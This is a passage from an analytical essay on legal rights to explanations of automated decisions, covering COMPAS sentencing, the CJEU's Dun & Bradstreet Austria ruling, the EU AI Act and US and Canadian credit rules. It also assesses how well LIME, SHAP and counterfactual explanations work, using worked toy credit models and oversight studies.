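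This shows that human reasons can do something that current machine explanations cannot, but how much this matters in practice is less clear. Peters says he knows of no study that directly compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. He infers that people mostly keep to their reasons from the fact that others rarely accuse them of inconsistency, but few people follow one judge's sentences closely enough to notice inconsistency. A commitment about future cases also does little for a defendant whose sentence is already wrong. A stated reason helps Loomis mainly because an appeal court can examine whether it is lawful and supported by the facts.

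The debate also concerns systems whose reasoning nobody can state, and COMPAS was not shown to be one. Northpointe knew how it weighed the factors and declined to say, so asking for the weights does not hold a machine to a standard that humans fail to meet. A published formula would apply the same weights to every defendant, which would make it more consistent than any judge even without a sense of commitment.

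### Whether the score's role made it acceptable

Buijsman tries to keep the benefits of opaque systems without giving up explanations. He looks at how people and systems work together, because an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one study he cites, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86 percent of the time. They were right in 53.9 percent of cases, slightly less often than a group without help (55.5 percent), because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Other studies found the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people rely too much on the system.

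He concludes that the role of the system matters most. An opaque system is acceptable if a person can still explain the final decision without referring to it. It is much harder to accept if its output is nearly the same as the decision and the person only checks it. In one of his examples, a system suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the doctor then makes the diagnosis from results she understands. In another, a health insurer's system automatically approves claims with high scores, and employees assess the rest without its help, so every customer whose claim is refused can get reasons from the person who refused it.

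He accepts that if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite these problems, concern for results gives no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. The arguments about self-advocacy and legitimacy would still apply.

On paper, "one factor among others" met this test in Loomis's case. The judge could point to the seriousness of the crime and to Loomis's failures under supervision, both reasons that Loomis could understand and dispute. Loomis's lawyer told the Supreme Court that he would not be challenging the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

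The judge's use of the score at sentencing is less reassuring. He had to decide whether Loomis could safely stay in the community, and the score predicted whether Loomis would reoffend, which is a very similar question. The judge saw the score before he decided and named it among his reasons for refusing probation. Unlike the insurer's employees, he did not form an independent view first.

The judge later said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his other findings. But the score came largely from the criminal record he had already considered, and corroboration has value only if it brings new information. Counting a man's 12 arrests once as history and again as part of a risk score makes the case against him look stronger than it is. Because Northpointe kept the weights secret, the judge could not tell how much of the score repeated what he already knew.

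The Supreme Court defended the sentence by saying that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". That may be true, and it would mean that Loomis suffered no harm. But it is a poor argument for allowing secret scores in general, since a score is useful to a judge only if it carries weight, and it then affects the sentence in a way that the defendant cannot answer. It is therefore not enough that the judge can give other reasons for the sentence, because a judge can nearly always find some in the file.

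A stricter version would require the judge to decide the sentence before seeing the score. She could write down the sentence and her reasons, then open the COMPAS report and explain any change on the record. An appeal court could compare the two versions to see how the score affected the sentence, instead of relying on the judge's memory. Corrections staff could still use the score after sentencing to plan treatment and supervision, which is what Northpointe designed it for and a use Loomis never objected to.

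## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Eric Loomis never found out how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. In the European Union, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects her. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), established what that explanation has to contain when it ruled on a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

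### From the refusal to the judgment

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a phone contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells credit assessments, had supplied the check. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.

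D&B went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had already told CK her score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not work out from this how D&B had arrived at the score, and that D&B should at least have properly explained why it could not tell her more.

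That decision became final, but D&B added nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had already done enough. CK challenged the city's decision before a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to hand over. The expert listed:

- the data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
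- the mathematical formula
- the value that D&B had given her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value
- scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest

The Vienna court also noticed that the score D&B had shown CK indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. Explaining the good score would not show CK why the operator had refused her. In February 2022, the court asked the CJEU how much D&B had to reveal and whether CK was entitled to check that the information was true.

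### When a score is itself the decision

CK's claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

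The phone operator, not D&B, had refused CK the contract. But the CJEU had already ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had supplied a bank with a woman's score, and the bank then refused her a loan. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person.

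The ruling closed a gap in the law. Without it, the agency would have owed the woman no explanation, although it knew how it had calculated the score. The bank would have had to answer her questions without knowing enough to do so.

"Strongly" is still open to interpretation. Article 22 probably applies if a bank employee approves whatever the score suggests, but probably not if the employee reads the whole application and sometimes overrules the score. The right therefore depends on how staff use the score, which an applicant cannot see.

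### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU held that D&B must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data D&B used and how.

Lawyers had argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. The Court found the right in Article 15, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand what led to it. This reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy, though the Court based it on the purpose of the GDPR.

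Under the judgment, D&B cannot comply by just sending CK the formula or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be short and clear enough. It also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain.

The Court suggested that it might be enough for D&B to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court offered this as an example that the Vienna court could accept, but did not require it.

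An invented scoring system shows what a customer would gain from an explanation. Suppose a company gives up to 25 points each for age, address, time at that address and previous phone contracts, and a customer needs 50 points to pass.

| Factor | Customer's points |
|---|---|
| Age | 18 |
| Address | 4 |
| Time at address | 15 |
| Previous contracts | 10 |
| Total | 47 |

The full scoring rules might run to many pages of postcodes and age bands. The company could instead tell the customer that she would have passed with an address worth 7 points, as addresses in most nearby districts are. She could then have the address corrected if it is out of date, or ask why her neighbours' debts should count against her if it is right. D&B's phrase "equal weighting" would also be true of this system, but it would give her nothing to correct or challenge.

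The counterfactual leaves a lot out. Three more points for age would also have been enough, so the company can choose which of several true statements to give her. It could mention her address but not her age, even though age might be the better ground for a complaint.

Short explanations may still help customers more than they hurt. The legal blog Data Protection Report cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on explanations of credit decisions. Participants who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average. This justifies giving customers short explanations, but not withholding the details from an expert who is helping them.

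### Checking that the explanation is true

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If D&B used one calculation for the phone operator and described another to CK, it has not complied, however readable the description. The Court said D&B must explain any difference between the result it gave her and the assessment that led to the refusal. The general right of access to personal data also entitles her to see the credit profile itself.

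CK has few ways to check what D&B tells her. The expert wanted her to have other people's scores so that she could check it, but those people have a right to privacy, and D&B says its method is secret. The CJEU ruled that disputed material must go to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that member states may not decide the outcome in advance with such a rule.

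This procedure would have helped Loomis, because nobody in the Wisconsin courtroom could find out whether COMPAS counted his sex against him. A European judge could order the company to disclose the weights to the court, even if the defendant never saw them. But *Data Protection Report* asks whether courts and authorities have the expertise to assess such material, and how a company could appeal an order to disclose it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data.

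The procedure is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court's decision, and it left the Vienna court to decide what D&B must tell CK. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. A right like this probably does more good when a regulator enforces it for everyone, or when companies prepare proper explanations before anyone asks.

### Two newer European rights

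The EU has since added two rights to an explanation. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers credit checks, and Article 86 of the 2024 AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. The table compares them with the GDPR.

| Provision | Who may ask whom | What triggers the right | What the answer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The person asks the organisation responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
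| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The consumer asks the lender | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person asks the organisation using the system | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |

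The newer rights still apply when a person makes the final decision, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal. The directive also lets consumers give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision. National laws based on the directive apply from 20 November 2026.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive applies instead. This seems right for ordinary loans. But the directive excludes contracts under which a customer pays in instalments for a continuing service, so it probably would not have covered CK's phone contract. If an employee had weighed her score and then refused her, the GDPR might not have given her a right to an explanation either, and Article 86 could have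 done so.

Górski, like Müller, thinks that a description of what the system did is not enough. In one of his examples, a loan applicant learns that the lender would have approved her if she had been 50 or younger. She can't become younger, and she still doesn't know whether the lender was legally allowed to consider her age. He would interpret the right to an explanation to include a legal justification for the decision.

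The CJEU did not go that far. It requires a company to describe what it did, but the description may not show that the company was right to do it. Still, a truthful description lets the applicant compare the company's conduct with the law. Article 18(3) of the directive requires credit checks to rest on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A borrower who learned that a lender had marked her down because of her sex could argue that the lender had broken this rule, and the lender would then have to justify its decision.

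### What the 2026 amendments changed

The AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with the duties for the other uses listed in Annex III. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028.

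The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same date for the Act's general application.

Even so, few people may be able to use Article 86 yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A company could argue that none of its systems will count as high-risk until December 2027.

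The treatment of existing systems could matter for longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to the companies that supply and use it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this also exempts those companies from Article 86. The exemption covers new copies of the same model too. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, warns that this gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. The CJEU may settle some of these doubts. According to *Data Protection Report*, the first case referred to it under the AI Act concerns the right to an explanation.

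In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in a bill separate from the AI Omnibus, which did not change the article. Under the draft, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. EDRi was still warning about the bill in June 2026.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It may not simply say that she fell short of the required score or its internal standards.

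The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant moved too recently. The reasons given must be ones the lender actually used. An American applicant therefore learns what mattered most but may learn less than CK about how it mattered.

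In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, said in a circular that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders cannot count on such guidance to last, since the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But even without the circular, lenders would have to give reasons under the statute and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for models that are hard to understand.

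### Evidence for a regulator in Canada

Canada's federal banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, addresses credit models by setting expectations for banks. Its Guideline E-23, published in final form in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers both AI models and older statistical ones. The regulator expects a bank to keep an inventory of its models, rate each one's risk, have people other than the developers review it, and monitor its performance in use. The bank should take more care with riskier models and, among other factors, has to consider how well people can explain a model.

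The guideline is addressed to banks and gives a refused borrower no right to an explanation. It protects her indirectly, because a bank that follows it is more likely to notice that a model has become inaccurate. For example, a credit model trained when jobs were plentiful may misjudge borrowers in a recession. CK could not have discovered such a problem from an explanation of her own score.

### Reasons, descriptions and evidence

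These laws may require a company to give reasons for one decision, describe how its system works, or provide evidence that the system works well. The table shows which rules impose each requirement.

| Demand | Rules that make it | Who receives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | Regulation B; the GDPR; the Consumer Credit Directive; Article 86, for the decision's main elements | The person affected |
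| A description of the system | The GDPR, for procedure and principles; the directive, for the logic; Article 86, for the system's role; the AI Act's high-risk duties | The person affected under the first three; organisations using the system and public authorities under the high-risk duties |
| Evidence that the system works | The AI Act's high-risk duties; Guideline E-23 | Mainly regulators, official assessors and a bank's own reviewers |

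A lender could give every applicant accurate reasons while its model wrongly refused thousands of good borrowers. Even a thoroughly tested model could refuse an applicant because of somebody else's unpaid bill, and she would need to know which data had counted against her to correct the mistake. These laws rarely let the person affected see how often the system is wrong, although that would help her decide whether a challenge was worth the trouble.

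None of these rules entitles a refused applicant to a full account of the model's computation. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and Article 86 requires the main elements of the decision. The CJEU held that a full account would not be an acceptable explanation, because the applicant could not follow it. Regulators may ask to see much more, and high-risk systems will also be subject to record-keeping duties, but a bank can satisfy a regulator with test results and documentation without tracing every parameter. The law therefore does not bar a lender from using a neural network simply because nobody can follow its calculations.

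The lender must still know enough about the network to give a short, true account. *Data Protection Report* points out that nobody yet knows what companies must provide when even a model's developers don't fully understand it, and that explanations of such models may only be approximate. This is partly a technical question about whether explanation methods can recover what a model actually did. The CJEU did not say how close an approximation must be, but it allowed no exception for complexity. If a lender cannot find out why its model refuses people, the safest way to comply is to use one it can understand.

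## Whether explanation methods can supply what the law asks

A lender that keeps an opaque credit model needs a separate method to explain its decisions. The best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. Each runs the model on altered versions of the applicant's data and draws conclusions from the results, without needing access to the model's parameters. These methods can give a refused applicant different reasons for the same decision, as a credit model small enough to check by hand shows.

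### One refusal, several main reasons

Suppose a lender records two facts about each applicant, whether her income is high (*I*) and whether she has lived at her address for a long time (*R*). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is

score = 50 + 20*I* + 10*R* + 20*IR*

and the lender approves anyone who reaches 80. The last term gives 20 more points only to people with both a high income and a long residence.

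| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | Refused |
| High income only | 70 | Refused |
| Long residence only | 60 | Refused |
| Both | 100 | Approved |

The applicant has neither, and she asks why the lender refused her.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the model with a simpler formula that only has to be accurate near the applicant:

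1. It makes up altered versions of her data.
2. It runs the model on each version.
3. It gives more weight to the versions that are closer to her real data.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

The toy model has only four possible versions. If each changed fact cuts a version's weight to a quarter, LIME gives income 24 points and residence 14. If all four versions have equal weight, it gives 30 and 20. A linear formula has no term for having both facts, so LIME spreads that bonus over the two, and the analyst's choice of weights determines how much of it appears in their scores. With more inputs, LIME samples the versions at random, so two runs with the same settings can differ.

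Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies them to a model's inputs. The share of input *j* is

*φ*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{j}</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) )

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have those of a reference applicant. One starts with the reference applicant and switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time. The Shapley value of input *j* is the average change in the score when *j* switches, taken over every possible order.

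With a reference applicant who has both a high income and a long residence, there are two orders. If income switches first, the score falls from 100 to 60, and residence then takes it down to 50. If residence switches first, the score falls from 100 to 70, and income takes it to 50. Income therefore accounts for −40 or −20, which averages −30, and residence for −10 or −30, which averages −20. Other reference applicants give other answers:

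| Reference applicant | Reference score | Due to income | Due to residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | −30 | −20 |
| High income only | 70 | −20 | 0 |
| Long residence only | 60 | 0 | −10 |

The applicant, the model and the score are the same in every row. The main reason changes because a Shapley value explains a difference between two applicants, and a fact they share cannot contribute to that difference. In practice, developers average the values over a reference group. If a fifth of the group had only a high income and the rest only a long residence, income would account for −4 and residence for −8, and the lender could truthfully name residence as the main reason. The official commentary on Regulation B gives American lenders some of this freedom by allowing them to compare an applicant either with people who only just passed or with everyone who applied.

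The explanation also depends on whether the lender is explaining the score or the decision. If it explains the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the comparison with an applicant who has both the income and the residence attributes exactly half of the refusal to each.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have reversed the decision, without assigning each input a share of the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations should search for such a change. In the toy model, the only change that works is to give the applicant both a high income and a long residence. Knowing this is more useful to her than any of the attributions. A letter that named income as the main reason would be true by most of the calculations above, but if she found a better-paid job and reapplied, she would score 70 and the lender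 would refuse her again.

### Limits that better software will not remove

The toy model has two inputs and one interaction. Real credit models have many more of both, and explanation methods often disagree about them. Krishna and colleagues documented this disagreement in 2022 and found that practitioners had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Even SHAP comes in several versions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of filling in the inputs that have not yet been switched. One draws them from the whole population, and the other only from people who match the applicant on the inputs already switched. The second version can attribute a refusal to a fact the model never uses, because that fact is correlated with one it does use. Regulation B requires lenders to give the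 reasons they actually used, so a refusal letter based on that version could state a false reason. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest lender can also build a discriminatory model whose LIME or SHAP explanations look harmless.

For a long time, the main theoretical support for these methods came from simple models. For example, LIME and SHAP both recover the coefficients of a linear model. In 2024, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this support does not extend to flexible models such as neural networks. Their theorems cover attributions that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the model's score and the reference score, and linear, meaning that the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. SHAP has both properties. With such methods, someone who uses the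 attributions to infer how the model responds to a change may do no better than random guessing.

A second toy model shows how this can happen:

score = 50 + 35*I* + 25*R* − 10*IR*

An applicant with neither fact again scores 50, and one with both scores 100. The Shapley values against that reference are again −30 for income and −20 for residence. But here a high income alone gives 85 points, which is enough for approval. A refused applicant given this explanation cannot tell which of the two models the lender uses, so she cannot tell whether a pay rise alone would get her approved. The lender could find out at once by running the model with a high income. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then testing it directly.

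Günther and colleagues asked how much any explanation of a single decision can reveal. Suppose an applicant knows only that the lender uses some kind of decision tree. Her score rules out every tree that would have given her a different score, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining trees are less complex as a set, not just fewer. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the models in a set could fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general.

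SHAP and counterfactual explanations both become informative if the lender also guarantees that the model is simple in some respect. For SHAP, the tree has to be shallow. For counterfactuals, there has to be a limit on how fast the score can change as the data change, so that one counterfactual also gives information about applicants with similar data. A lender could also guarantee that an explanation holds for all data close to the applicant's. Without such additions, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that these methods would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act.

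Their standard is stricter than some applicants need. The explanation "You would have been approved with a high income and long residence" reveals almost nothing about how a complex model treats other people, but it is true and answers a question this applicant has. The result is a bigger problem for an auditor who hopes to learn how a model works in general by collecting explanations of individual decisions.

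### Why an odd explanation does not overturn a decision

An applicant who thinks the lender made a mistake needs evidence that the refusal was wrong. Advice on how to succeed next time, which researchers call recourse, does not provide this because it assumes the refusal was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define "wrong" by the lender's own standards, because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court.

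Suppose a lender wants to approve people who will repay, and accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold *τ* of 90 percent. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would in fact repay, *p*(*x*) the true share of people with her characteristics *x* who repay, and *p̂*(*x̃*) the model's estimate from the data on file, which may contain errors. There are then three decisions to compare:

| Decision | The lender approves if |
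|---|---|
| Actual | *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ* |
| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > *τ* |
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 |

If 93 percent of people like the applicant repay but the model estimates 85 percent, the refusal is epistemically incorrect, and she can contest it because the lender has misjudged what her data show. The refusal is normatively incorrect if only 80 percent of people like her repay but she would have been one of them, because the lender drew the right conclusion from her data but turned away someone it wanted as a customer.

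Legal scholars have often assumed that explanations help here because people can compare them with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of 1,000 German loans with 20 facts about each. They trained a large decision tree and looked for the refused applicant closest to approval. This person had asked for a loan of 1,344, and the model would have approved a request for 38 more. LIME, an explanation method, also gave the loan amount a positive weight toward approval. Asking for more money should not make anyone a better risk, so something is wrong with the model.

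The refusal may still be correct, because the mistake may be the approval of a similar applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this with an example in which a lender should approve everyone whose true chance of repaying is above 0.5, but its faulty model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 learns that the lender would have approved her at 0.26 and objects that two such similar people deserve the same decision. She is right, but the lender should refuse them both, since both are below 0.5.

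They reach the same conclusion for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds a short rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. Even if common sense is correct, a clash between it and the explanation shows only that the model is wrong about somebody similar. For most people, most models are wrong about somebody similar. If common sense is mistaken, the clash shows nothing. For example, a very high income can be a fair reason for a lower score, because it sometimes comes from unsteady self-employment.

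The German example may overstate how useful explanations are for finding faults, because the researchers had deliberately let the tree grow until it overfitted. The tree was right about 68 percent of the time, while calling everybody a good risk would have been right about 70 percent of the time. A lender's model would probably contain fewer such absurdities, and they would be harder to find.

Huang and Grote preserve part of the idea by requiring less evidence to trigger a review than to overturn a decision. Discovering that a larger loan would have been approved is easily enough to trigger a review, since any sensible lender would want a person to look at the file.

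A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination, because it may show that a model would have treated the same person differently if only her race had been different. But an employer that can choose between true counterfactuals may mention a missing year of experience and leave out race. Some discrimination also has the structure of the toy credit model. A black woman might have fared no better as a white woman or a black man, but better as a white man. Ruling this out requires testing every combination of changes to protected characteristics, which means 31 tests for five yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

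### Evidence that does support a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that give a lender reason to change its decision, none of which is an explanation in the usual sense.

Incorrect data are the simplest case. An applicant who can see the lender's data on her may find a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. She also needs to know whether the mistake affected the decision. If the toy lender had wrongly recorded a short residence, the correction would raise her score from 50 to 60 without changing the decision, but if it had got both facts wrong, her score should have been 100. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to be allowed to run the model on a limited number of corrected inputs. The lender can hardly object that the result is unreliable, because it relies on the same model for everyone else.

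Counterfactuals are a poor way of finding errors in the data behind a decision. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. Asking the customer to check the data on file would be more reliable.

The applicant may also have evidence that the model did not use. If a detection program flags a student's essay as cheating, she can show her professor earlier drafts. A borrower might show a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more wrong decisions on average than one with less. Lenders have no ideal model, and usually have no model at all for a document that nobody expected. An employee has to judge how much the contract matters, so here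 the applicant needs a person with the authority to change the decision.

The most novel proposal concerns predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, and these can change individual decisions without changing overall accuracy. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 of them would approve an applicant whom its chosen model refused. Unless the lender has good grounds for preferring its own model, the applicant can say that she was refused by chance.

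Freiesleben and colleagues show that the smaller of the two shares, here 30 percent, is a minimum for the probability that a model picked at random from such a set is wrong about this applicant. That probability describes how the lender arrived at its model, and is easily misread as the chance that a particular refusal is mistaken. If the split were 70 for refusal and 30 for approval, the minimum would still be 30 percent, but the refused applicant would have a much weaker case. Agreement between the models would not prove a refusal right either. They all learn from the same records, so they can all make the same mistake, as every model in Pittsburgh might have done by treating asthma as protection against pneumonia.

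Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all this. The right to give one's point of view fits overruling evidence well, and under the preamble, organisations should correct inaccurate data and keep the risk of error low. The argument is weaker for predictive multiplicity, because 99 models that the lender never used are not part of the procedure it applied to a person's data. Training them would also cost money. The researchers reply that if a lender cannot support people who want to contest its decisions, it should perhaps not automate those decisions.

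With unlimited test queries, a competitor could reconstruct the model, and someone might infer private information about the people in its training data, so Huang and Grote accept a limit on the number of queries. They add that many people would not know what to ask, much as a patient with a headache may not realise which of her habits is relevant. They propose that case workers who know the model and the law help applicants choose their queries. This would be expensive, and they leave open how much expense is reasonable.

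### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

The AI Act also relies on people inside organisations to oversee high-risk systems. Explanations that helped these people spot errors would be valuable even if applicants could do little with them. The best evidence on whether explanations help in this way comes from fields other than lending.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw predictions from a sound AI model for some patients and, for others, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. To test explanations, the researchers randomly chose which clinicians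 would also see heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted features that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as low bone density. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sound predictions | +2.9 |
| Sound predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 |
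| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The clinicians knew enough medicine to see that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and the heatmaps showed them where to look. Even so, the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Seeing the whole model can even make people worse at correcting its mistakes. In the experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone got the same predictions, but some people also saw the model's formula. A formula with only two inputs helped them predict the model's output but not decide when to ignore it. The model priced some unusual apartments far too high, such as a small one with three bathrooms,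 and people who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes. The researchers suspect that the additional information overloaded them. This counts against interpretable models as well as post-hoc explanations, though the participants, unlike the doctors in the pneumonia project, were not experts with time to study the formula.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports more encouraging results from five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the system also marked its route, because following a line is much quicker than solving the maze. In easy mazes, marking the route made no difference. An explanation seems to help when it makes an answer quicker to check, but one such as "income: −30"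 doesn't give a loan officer a way to check a refusal.

### Approximation or justification

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate an opaque system's reasoning. It argues that they can still improve people's understanding of how the system behaves, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify decisions they make using the system.

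The claim about grasping a system's behaviour is reasonable. LIME's 24 and 14 points correctly show that both facts help and that income helps more, though they don't describe how the toy model actually works. The claim about accuracy fits Jabbour's experiment, in which clinicians did slightly better with heatmaps when the model was sound, but not when it was biased. The claim about justification is the most doubtful. A doctor can use a heatmap to find a shadow on the lung and then justify her diagnosis by the shadow, but a credit officer who repeats an attribution has not found an independent reason for the decision.

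Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, raises a more basic objection: anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation and not the model. The objection holds for LIME, which builds a second model, and for the shortcuts developers use when exact Shapley values would take too long to compute (20 inputs give more than a million combinations to run). It does not apply to a counterfactual that the lender has confirmed by running the real model, since that is a fact about the model.

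Górski thinks applicants are owed a legal justification, and he would leave technical explanations to developers. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it to others. A judge isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind her ruling, but if she relies on an expert witness, she has to explain why the expert's opinion supports it. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise explain why the score supports its decision. In his earlier studies, lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and similar tools were unsure what to make of it. He calls a right to explanation that delivers only such output a regulatory fiction.

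Górski's proposal would give applicants reasons they could contest, because a lender would have to set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules, and connect them to the result. But a lender could write a persuasive justification for a decision that its model made on other grounds. Górski suggests that a language model might draft the text from the case file and the output of technical explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to keep it accurate, though he acknowledges that such models sometimes state falsehoods as fact. Such a justification can show that a refusal would have been lawful if the lender had made it for the stated reasons. Someone still has to check that these were the reasons, which requires the technical evidence he wants to keep from applicants.

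### A ranking of methods against the AI Act

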